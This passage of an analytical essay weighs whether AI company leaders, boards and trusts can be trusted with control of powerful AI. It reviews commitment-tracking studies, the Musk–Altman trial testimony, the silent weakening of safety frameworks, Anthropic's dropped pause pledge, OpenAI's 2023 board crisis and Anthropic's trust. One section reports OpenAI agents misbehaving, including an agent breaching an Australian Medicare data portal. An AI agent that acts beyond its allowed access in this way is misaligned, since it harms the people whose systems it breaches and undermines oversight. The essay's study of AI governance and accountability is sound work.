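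These experiments are very different from control of powerful AI. The participants were mostly students, and leaders in the longer Swiss experiment earned an average of $59. Nobody spent years surrounded by flatterers or feared prison if they gave up power. Plenty of people who would take a few extra dollars from a stranger would never help to overthrow a government, so the 59% is not an estimate of t. But meeting a 1% threshold requires t to be below 1%. Small amounts of power over small amounts of money changed the behaviour of so many people that showing t is that low would take very good evidence, which nobody has.

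### Leaders with long careers

Institutions may judge their members better than outsiders can, because they watch them for decades. In *Indispensable* (2012), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda distinguishes "filtered" leaders, who rose through a long career in the relevant institutions, from "unfiltered" ones, who came from outside or rose quickly. Filtering removes unusual people, so filtered leaders are fairly similar to one another. Mukunda compared US presidents' earlier careers with historians' rankings of their performance, and found that filtered presidents tended to rank in the middle while unfiltered ones were more often near the top or the bottom. Abraham Lincoln, who had served a single term in Congress, is the best-known example of a successful unfiltered president.

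For most jobs, it is unclear whether less variation among leaders is good, since an organisation that avoids disastrous leaders also misses exceptional ones like Lincoln. Less variation is much more attractive when abuse of power would do 99 times as much harm as good use would do good. Small differences in spread also matter a lot at the extremes. Suppose that leaders' characters follow a bell curve, and that only those at least three units below average would seize power. If filtered leaders have a standard deviation of 1 unit, about 0.13% of them would seize power. If unfiltered leaders have the same average but a standard deviation of 1.5 units, about 2.3% would, or 17 times as many.

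There have been fewer than fifty presidents, so reclassifying a few careers or revising a few reputations could noticeably change Mukunda's result. Historians rank presidents partly by taste, and they favor those who led the country through great crises. Voters may also be more willing to choose an outsider when a crisis is coming, so the crisis, rather than the lack of filtering, could explain some of the extreme rankings. The rankings measure overall performance, and a president can rank badly without abusing power.

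Institutions also select for the behavior they reward. Over time, a company that prizes growth may remove people who would slow it down and keep those who are good at hiding their ambitions. Stalin's colleagues had many opportunities to observe him during the two decades he spent in the Bolshevik party before he came to lead it.

Still, filtering probably helps on average, because it gives many colleagues many chances to notice something wrong. Most founders of AI companies have not been through it. That is a reason to be less sure about them, whether we judge them trustworthy or not, and to want more evidence before giving one of them irrevocable power. A career official or long-serving general would be safer in this respect, although their institutions never tested anyone with power on this scale either.

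## How well AI companies and their leaders have kept their word

Few leaders of AI companies have had long careers in institutions that could monitor their conduct, but their companies have made dozens of public promises since 2023. Outsiders can check some of these promises against what the companies did next.

### Promises to governments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 yes-or-no indicators to measure whether the companies had followed through. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator.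 They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats.

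A company can score zero even if it kept its promise, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and too much detail about security can help attackers. Suppose half of the companies that keep a commitment would publish proof of it. Companies that break it have no proof to publish, so they are twice as likely to show none. If only a fifth of those that keep it would publish proof, which may well be true for security, companies that break it are only 1.25 times as likely to show none. The low scores on model weights are therefore a good reason to demand more information, but only weak evidence that the companies left their models unprotected.

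Some points were also easy to earn. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would have done anyway to sell them. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores can't show whether a company acted because it had promised to.

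At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 hadn't published a framework by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. Publishing a framework takes little effort, so failing to do it is fairly strong evidence that a company didn't take the agreement seriously. For the same reason, publishing one does little to show that a company would keep the harder part of the agreement and give up a dangerous model.

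### A wider safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The evidence went up to 3 June 2026 and included survey answers from five of the companies. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

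| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Overall score (Future of Life Institute) | Governance grade (Future of Life Institute) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 | B |
| Google | 77% | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | did not sign | 0.65 | F |

Anthropic got the highest overall score, equivalent to a C+. No company scored above a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks from future systems.

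The two studies rank the companies in nearly the same order, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both give higher scores to companies that publish more. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. This seriously limits its grades as a measure of honesty, because a company that lied convincingly about its safety tests would get a better grade than one that admitted to doing them badly.

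Anthropic's first place is more believable because there is less reason to suspect the institute of favouring it. The institute's chair, its chief executive and one of the seven experts later signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the November 2026 declaration that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. Even so, Anthropic ranked first among companies that the experts graded from mediocre to failing.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. The experts complained of a "moving goalpost".

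### What Sam Altman's colleagues said under oath

Scores for whole companies reveal little about whether their leaders tell the truth. The best public evidence of that comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now competes with it through xAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages and Altman removed as chief executive, while OpenAI called the lawsuit an attempt to undermine a competitor. Each side was therefore looking for the most damaging information about the other, but lying under oath is a crime, so testimony is usually better evidence than an interview.

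Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, and briefly ran the company after its board fired Altman in 2023. In recorded testimony quoted in The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, she said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said he was sometimes deceptive with her. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also reported that she said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. The Standard reported that she accused Altman of "creating chaos", but Bloomberg Government reported that she said this of Musk.

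A specific accusation of lying matters more than a general complaint about dishonesty, which is hard to weigh because few people always tell the truth. Peters reports in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied* that Murati testified Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the company's deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked her whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No".

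This accusation is about whether Altman reported honestly on a system's safety checks, which a controller of powerful AI must be trusted to do. It can also be checked, because the legal department either gave that advice or didn't. Murati's answer doesn't settle what Altman believed at the time, since he may have misunderstood the lawyers. Emails from the lawyers would be much better evidence of what he believed than more opinions about his character.

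Other former colleagues criticised Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, both members of the board that fired Altman, and asked about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he had a financial stake. People who worked together and discussed the same events are not fully independent witnesses. Still, several of a chief executive's closest colleagues rarely say such things in court, and this would be even rarer if he were generally straightforward with them.

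Altman answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Honest and dishonest people would both say this, so it has a likelihood ratio of about 1. According to Axios, he also testified that Musk, his accuser, had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to Musk's children after his death. If true, this is a good reason not to give Musk control of powerful AI, but it has no bearing on whether Altman misled Murati.

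Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not decide whether Altman had kept his promises. The trial testimony is strong enough that a board should not accept Altman's word alone that a model has passed a safety check, but it reveals little about whether he would try to seize power.

### OpenAI's disclosure of incidents

OpenAI's candour with outsiders came into question soon after the trial. In June 2026, one of its AI agents breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. OpenAI has since published accounts of other incidents. By mid-October, Fortune had counted 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

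The most important fact about the Medicare breach is when OpenAI's staff found out. If they knew in June, then for about three months they didn't tell a foreign government that its systems had been breached. If they found out much later, the failure was one of competence, because the company wasn't watching its agents closely enough. Either would count against trusting OpenAI with more powerful agents, but only the first would count against its honesty.

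Publishing 19 embarrassing cases is better evidence of candour than a promise to be transparent, because a company with something to hide would be reluctant to do so. The evidence would be stronger if the company had published the accounts promptly, and outsiders can't tell whether the list is complete. Comparing companies by how many incidents they report would be a mistake, because a company that reported none would look the safest.

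### Telling a revised policy from a broken promise

Companies wrote their safety policies before anyone knew what later models would be like, so they were bound to change some of them. They may also tighten their internal practice while simplifying the public document, or do the reverse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders can hardly tell learning from backsliding if a company doesn't explain what it changed and why. Four questions can help:

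1. Did the company announce the change?
2. Did it explain the change?
3. Did the change cost the company anything?
4. Did the original promise allow for it?

Announcing and explaining a change to a commitment is evidence of honesty, because a company that wanted to mislead people would prefer them not to notice. But it doesn't make the company reliable. A company that openly abandons a promise has still broken it, unless the promise's original wording allowed the change.

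How a rule change affects a company's business is evidence about the company's motive for making it. A company that tightens a rule at its own expense is probably not being opportunistic. A company that drops a rule just before the rule would have blocked a profitable release may well be, although honest companies also drop rules that turn out to be expensive and useless.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks and checked whether each substantive change in commitments appeared in the company's own account of the revision. Where a company had published an account, 30% of the changes were missing from it. Another 34% appeared only vaguely, as when a company said it had changed some procedural commitments but didn't list them. Among existing commitments that changed, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

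Companies also failed to clearly announce 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Learning that a company didn't clearly announce a change should therefore multiply the odds that it was a weakening, rather than a strengthening, by only about 1.35. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to conceal anything, since the people who write these accounts may be keenest to describe what they have added. AI models did much of the classification, and no other person independently repeated it.

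Neither California law nor the European Union's code of practice yet requires developers to list every commitment they have changed. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their framework. The EU code requires a changelog.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most disputed change of this kind is Anthropic's. In September 2023, the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called a "public commitment" (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous abilities. If Anthropic's ability to build more capable models outpaced its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models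 that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separated its own plans, which it intends to follow regardless of what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following on its own. Some commitments now apply only when Anthropic is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. The company also promised regular reports on the risks of its models, outside review of some of those reports, and a published list of safety goals. It called these goals "not hard commitments", but said it would publicly grade its progress towards them.

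Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It said its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they would help someone make a weapon. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". In the new policy, Anthropic adds that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

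Anthropic clearly announced and explained the main change but was less open about the details. Zhu found 86 substantive changes in this revision, of which Anthropic left 27 out of its account and mentioned 31 only vaguely. One omitted change removed a commitment to maintain a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the only company that publishes marked-up copies of its revisions, which show every edit, but it didn't publish one for this revision, its largest.

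Anthropic could have retreated from its pledge in a way that few people would have noticed. It had not yet defined most of the safeguards for the higher levels, so it could have made them easy to meet and technically kept the pledge. Anthropic said it rejected this option because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. The company instead chose a change that was certain to attract criticism, which is fairly good evidence of honesty.

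The change lost Anthropic some goodwill, but it also removed the possibility of a very expensive pause. A company that cared only about money would probably have made the same change. That doesn't prove Anthropic had a bad motive, since its argument about competitors could be correct even though it is also convenient.

It is harder to say whether the original promise allowed for the change. Anthropic said in 2023 that the framework would "evolve over time". Holden Karnofsky, who explained the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

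The 2023 text gave them good reason to, because the sentence containing the pledge had no exception for competitors. In a footnote about how to set the safety levels, Anthropic also rejected the argument that danger from other companies' models would make it acceptable for its own to pose a catastrophic risk, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". Anthropic dropped the pledge before the circumstances that might have excused doing so arose. It said in 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while reckless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

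In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it accountable. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another commenter said people had chosen jobs because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he would never have agreed to a policy in which only the details could change, and that he had always hoped such policies would lead to regulation rather than voluntary pauses. He also said he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom.

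Karnofsky's intentions seem to have been consistent, but outsiders had to rely on what Anthropic published and what its staff told them. Judged by those statements, Anthropic broke a promise, and did so mostly in the open. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow. They are right, but this also means the old commitment was less reliable than people thought when they relied on it.

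Anthropic's safety policy did affect what the company did when compliance was manageable. In May 2025, Anthropic put in place the safeguards the policy required for models that might help make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards and that the burden was reasonable. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything, which goes too far given this evidence. But Anthropic gave up the pledge when it expected compliance to become much more difficult. This is roughly what we would expect from either an honest company under commercial pressure or a company that keeps promises only when doing so is easy.

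### Mikhail Samin's charges

Critics had accused Anthropic of bad faith before this. In November 2025, Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, published a long list of charges and concluded that the company was untrustworthy. Some of the charges concern documents that anyone can compare.

Samin's strongest charge about the safety policy is that Anthropic dropped a deadline it had set for itself. In 2023 the company promised to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models", meaning that it would design the tests for one level of danger before training models at the level below. Samin says it removed this promise in October 2024 without announcing it, and acknowledged the removal only in the changelog of the next version, in March 2025. The original wording supports him. Anthropic had said that the policy would evolve, but that doesn't excuse the removal,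 because this promise was about how the policy would evolve. The company had left the higher levels undefined on the understanding that it would define each one in time. The change was unannounced, saved the company work, and went against the original promise, so it looks more like a broken promise than the withdrawal of the pause pledge does, although it mattered less.

Samin also says that Anthropic silently dropped a commitment to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Zhu, working separately, also classified the October 2024 version's softening of the pause pledge as silent. This matters for judging what happened in 2026, because a company that had stopped preparing for a pause would find it harder to carry one out.

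Another charge concerns a policy change in May 2025, a week before Anthropic released the first model that needed its stricter protections. Anthropic stopped requiring protection against theft by employees with any access to the systems that process model weights. It looks bad that the company relaxed a standard just before having to meet it, but it did not hide the edit. Zhu reports that Anthropic published marked-up copies of its revisions from that version onwards.

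No document can settle whether Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier of AI abilities. Samin reports that two early investors left conversations with Amodei believing that the company would release only models no better than those already available. In March 2024, Anthropic released a model that it described as advancing the frontier. Some employees have said that holding back was a priority at the time and never a commitment. If several people separately got the same impression, Amodei probably said something that encouraged it, but their recollections can't show whether he made a promise, spoke carelessly or later changed his mind.

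Anthropic had concealed clauses that stopped former staff from criticising it. According to Samin, OpenAI withdrew similar clauses in May 2024 after they became public, but Anthropic said nothing about its own until July, when an outsider revealed them. Anthropic then released people from the clauses, though by its own account it had already been removing such terms. An honest company could have been slow to remove them, but it is harder to explain why it would have made them secret in the first place.

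Samin's charges about lobbying are more mixed. Amodei told the US Senate in July 2023 that he favoured mandatory testing and auditing. The next year, Anthropic asked California to amend a safety bill, SB 1047, by removing penalties that would apply before any catastrophe had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices and that its own policy had turned out to be full of ambiguities. This was a large and convenient change of position, but it didn't break a promise, because Amodei had testified about what the law should be. A factual claim by one of Anthropic's cofounders is easier to test. The cofounder said that New York's RAISE Act posed a risk to smaller companies, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A company smaller than Google could spend that much, but most readers would have thought of ordinary startups, so the remark was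 at least misleading.

### Whether changing your mind is deceit

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher with about two-thirds of his wealth in shares of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, agreed that Anthropic had done various shady things and that someone should collect them in one place. But he thought Samin was trying to lower trust in Anthropic rather than to understand it. He argued that leaders of AI companies sometimes have to change their minds, so a critic should ask how far a gap between their words and actions is evidence of deceit. He also said that outsiders underestimate how many things these leaders are handling at once, and how easily a broadly trustworthy person could mishandle a few. He wanted Samin to name the standard by which Anthropic was "untrustworthy".

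Samin replied that a simple conclusion can be accurate even about a complicated organisation. Another commenter thought that intent was irrelevant. In this commenter's view, Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them, and the practical question was whether to expect it to keep future commitments when it had an incentive not to.

Ngo's objection is a good reason not to call Anthropic's leaders liars, since most of the changes could have honest explanations. It is a much weaker objection to predicting that the company will drop more commitments under commercial pressure. Sincere people who often change their minds under such pressure are not much safer to rely on than insincere ones. For someone deciding whether to give a company irrevocable power, the prediction matters more than whether its leaders lied.

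The same distinction helps in judging *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which Samin also signed. Its charge that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is true of several changes in 2024 and of many details in 2026, but not of the largest change, which Anthropic announced itself. The charge that the company lobbied for "self-serving regulation" needs evidence other than Samin's, because most of his examples show Anthropic resisting rules that would have bound it. The signers would have to point to a rule that Anthropic promoted and that hurt its competitors more than itself.

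### How the other companies compare

Anthropic has attracted the most criticism over its pledges partly because it made the most of them. Adding up Zhu's counts for each company gives this comparison:

| Company | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Missing from the company's account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 48 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 10 | 24% |
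| Google DeepMind | 23 | 17 | 19 | 27% |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 | 42% |
| xAI | 43 | 23 | 22 | published no accounts |

The figures for Anthropic cover its two largest revisions and leave out the ones with marked-up copies. They don't show that Anthropic is the least reliable of the five, because a company with detailed commitments has more to weaken. The counts also give a small procedural edit the same weight as the loss of a pause pledge. They do show that Anthropic's critics did not invent a pattern. There is little reason to suspect that the classification was biased against the company, since the models that helped with it were versions of Anthropic's own Claude.

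OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. In the next version of its framework, it made this optional and did not list the change among the 12 items in its changelog. The Future of Life Institute's experts also noted that OpenAI can now adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group as well.

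Google DeepMind used to set one of its danger thresholds partly by whether AI was substantially speeding up AI research compared with 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as an example. It replaced this test with a comparison to unspecified "historical rates", which is much harder for outsiders to check, but announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The announcement was worse than saying nothing, because anyone who trusted it would have believed the opposite of what happened. The experts also judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier commitments to pause.

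Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added many new ones, though the experts say it too has retreated on pausing. They also marked it down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. xAI has revised its framework four times and never published an account of what it changed. It therefore hasn't described its changes misleadingly, but it fails the first two questions every time. The experts also found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team.

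## Whether checks on AI companies have held when tested

A company that writes its own safety promises can also rewrite them, so the public needs someone else who can stop it. Boards, trustees, regulators and courts have some power to do this. To work as checks, they have to be independent of the company, know what it is doing, have the power to stop it, and keep that power when its leaders resist. Most of them have never faced serious resistance, but OpenAI's board did in 2023.

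### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had almost complete formal power over the company. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. OpenAI had advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

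OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave the public and staff no examples. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever changed sides and signed their letter. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

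The directors had good reason to worry about how little they knew. Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, later said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati. Sutskever admitted he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people involved. He also thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced, and said he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly about the dismissal.

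So the board had independence and formal power, but its information came from very few people, and its decision was reversed when people resisted it. It might have done better if it had shown its evidence to Murati's colleagues, warned Microsoft, and found a successor whom the staff would accept. But the board kept its plan secret partly to avoid such resistance, since warning people about a plan to dismiss a powerful chief executive gives him time to stop it.

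The employees also had a stake in the outcome. Many were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal endangered the sale. They signed before they could see the board's evidence, and often after watching colleagues sign. The seven hundred signatures therefore show that Altman was popular and that the staff feared for the company, but little about whether he had misled the board.

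At OpenAI, employees' power to refuse to help a leader protected the chief executive from his board, although people who distrust AI companies often hope it will be used against bad leaders. Such power helps whoever the employees prefer, which is good for the public only if the employees are well informed and have no strong financial reason to prefer one side. If AI replaced most of the staff, a board could dismiss a chief executive with much less disruption, provided the AI systems obeyed the board rather than the chief executive.

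The settlement that brought Altman back also required an investigation. OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety. Altman then rejoined the board.

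The people who commissioned this investigation got their board seats through the settlement, and OpenAI never published the full report. The finding about safety is also less clear than it looks, because Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal. A director who can't rely on a chief executive's account of safety checks could accurately describe the problem as one of trust or one of safety.

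The outcome depended on Altman's popularity and on Microsoft's money. The staff may have corrected a mistake by the board, but the outcome would probably have been the same if the board had been right. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Losing could have influenced their view, but they were also two of the very few people who had tried to use such a power.

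One case can justify a large change of opinion when there are almost no others. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that boards like this win 80% of such fights and that they win only 20%. After seeing a board lose once, they should be 80% confident in the lower figure.

### OpenAI after its restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. This is some of the better evidence that an outside check can work, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want the change and two officials it could not dismiss helped prevent it.

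The company completed a different restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove all of those directors, and received about 26% of the shares. Under terms negotiated by the attorneys general, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.

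The committee has enough formal power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the board of the business. When the Associated Press asked him in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, however, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. So if the committee has never intervened, outsiders can't tell whether it had no need to or didn't dare to.

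The foundation is a weaker check on the company than its powers suggest. Nearly all of its directors, including Altman, the chief executive, also sit on the company's board, so most of them would have to discipline a board they belong to. The foundation's shares also give it a large financial interest in the company's success. It has more to lose by defying Altman than it did in 2023, and fewer of its directors are separate from the company.

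The two attorneys general are more independent because voters elect them. Their role is especially important because members of the public usually can't sue to make a charity keep to its purpose. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement, and the company has to notify them before making major changes to its governance. But they can't see inside the models, so they would have to learn about a problem from OpenAI, a whistleblower or the press.

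Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court to enforce the 2025 terms. Other states have sued OpenAI over other matters. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight attorneys general followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press. The eight accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. These suits could cost the company money and force it to change its products, but they don't concern who controls it.

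### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic designed its check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before it needed one. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and elect a share of its directors that grows over time to a majority. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees have since chosen their own successors. The trust's legal designers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it exists to serve a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries. Trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

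Anthropic called the trust an experiment and did not want to be stuck with a bad design, so it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitored AI companies on his website AI Lab Watch, objected in 2024 that outsiders could not tell how strong Anthropic's trust was. Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust or said how large a supermajority of stockholders was needed to overrule the trustees. Amazon and Google owned a lot of the stock, so a few investors might have been able to do it. Even if investors never used that power, trustees might avoid displeasing them for fear of losing their own powers. The only good reason he could think of for the secrecy was that the details would look bad.

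He then obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that changing the trust's powers in the charter required a stockholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the board. Once the trust had elected three of five directors, those three could block any such change. He found nothing bad in the charter and called this a small reason to think better of the trust. The secrecy had therefore been weaker evidence of a bad design than he had suggested, although the trust agreement could still contain a way around the charter. Shortly before the share offering, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust's terms were still undisclosed.

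The trustees have also been slow to use the powers they clearly have. Stein-Perlman found in 2024 that they had not replaced two trustees who had left months earlier. In April 2026 the trust appointed its fourth director on a board of seven, which gave it a majority for the first time. The majority lasted only a few weeks, because one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. That left three directors from the trust and three from other shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie on most questions, which gave him the deciding vote. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October.

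### What the share offering disclosed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the sale documents show much more clearly how votes are divided. The company's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that this vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on general matters, which removes much of Stein-Perlman's original worry about large investors.

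The founders are now the people most able to resist the trust. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust elects only three directors outright. It nominates the fourth, who would often have the deciding vote, but a board committee must consent to appointing or removing that person. Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control this committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most board seats. Anthropic has used the exemption to put a founder, its president Daniela Amodei, on the committee, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

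If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees may be better judges than investors, because they know more about the models and many joined for the company's mission. But they also own shares and work for the founders. In a serious dispute between the trust and Dario Amodei, the decision could fall to employees, the same group that brought Altman back at OpenAI.

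Even a full set of four trust-elected directors would have to be unanimous to outvote three who side with the founders. Suppose that each is independently willing to oppose the founders on a costly safety decision, and that a fourth director who had to be acceptable to the founders is half as likely to be willing as the others:

| Chance that each director is willing | All four chosen freely by the trust | Fourth acceptable to the founders |
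| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 66% | 33% |
| 70% | 24% | 12% |
| 50% | 6% | 3% |

The trust could improve these odds by replacing directors who refused to act, but that takes time. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees can't make everyday decisions, so if they disagree with the directors they have to remove them, and they may be unable to remove a majority. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing also denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy.

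The trustees' knowledge of AI is another weakness. One of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, was a leading AI safety researcher. In October 2026, the four trustees were a global health expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. These trustees may be excellent at noticing an improper attempt to gain power, but they would depend much more on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was safe.

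No public evidence shows that the trust has ever forced Anthropic's leaders to do something they opposed. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause, and no trustee is known to have objected publicly. The trustees may have agreed with the decision or argued against it in private. Anthropic's documents show that the trust could cause the company's founders real difficulty, but not whether it would. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The answer would be much better evidence than any clause in the charter.

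### Founder control at Meta

Founders of other technology companies also keep control through special shares, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement with theirs. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, which gave him about 61% of the votes in 2025 although he owned only around 13% of the company. He can therefore elect the whole board. The directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them and get his job back.

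Meta's other shareholders have tested this arrangement many times. They regularly propose giving every share one vote, and most of the votes cast by people other than Zuckerberg and his allies have supported these proposals. They fail every time because he votes against them. Meta's board can still advise and inform him, but it can't stop him without his consent.

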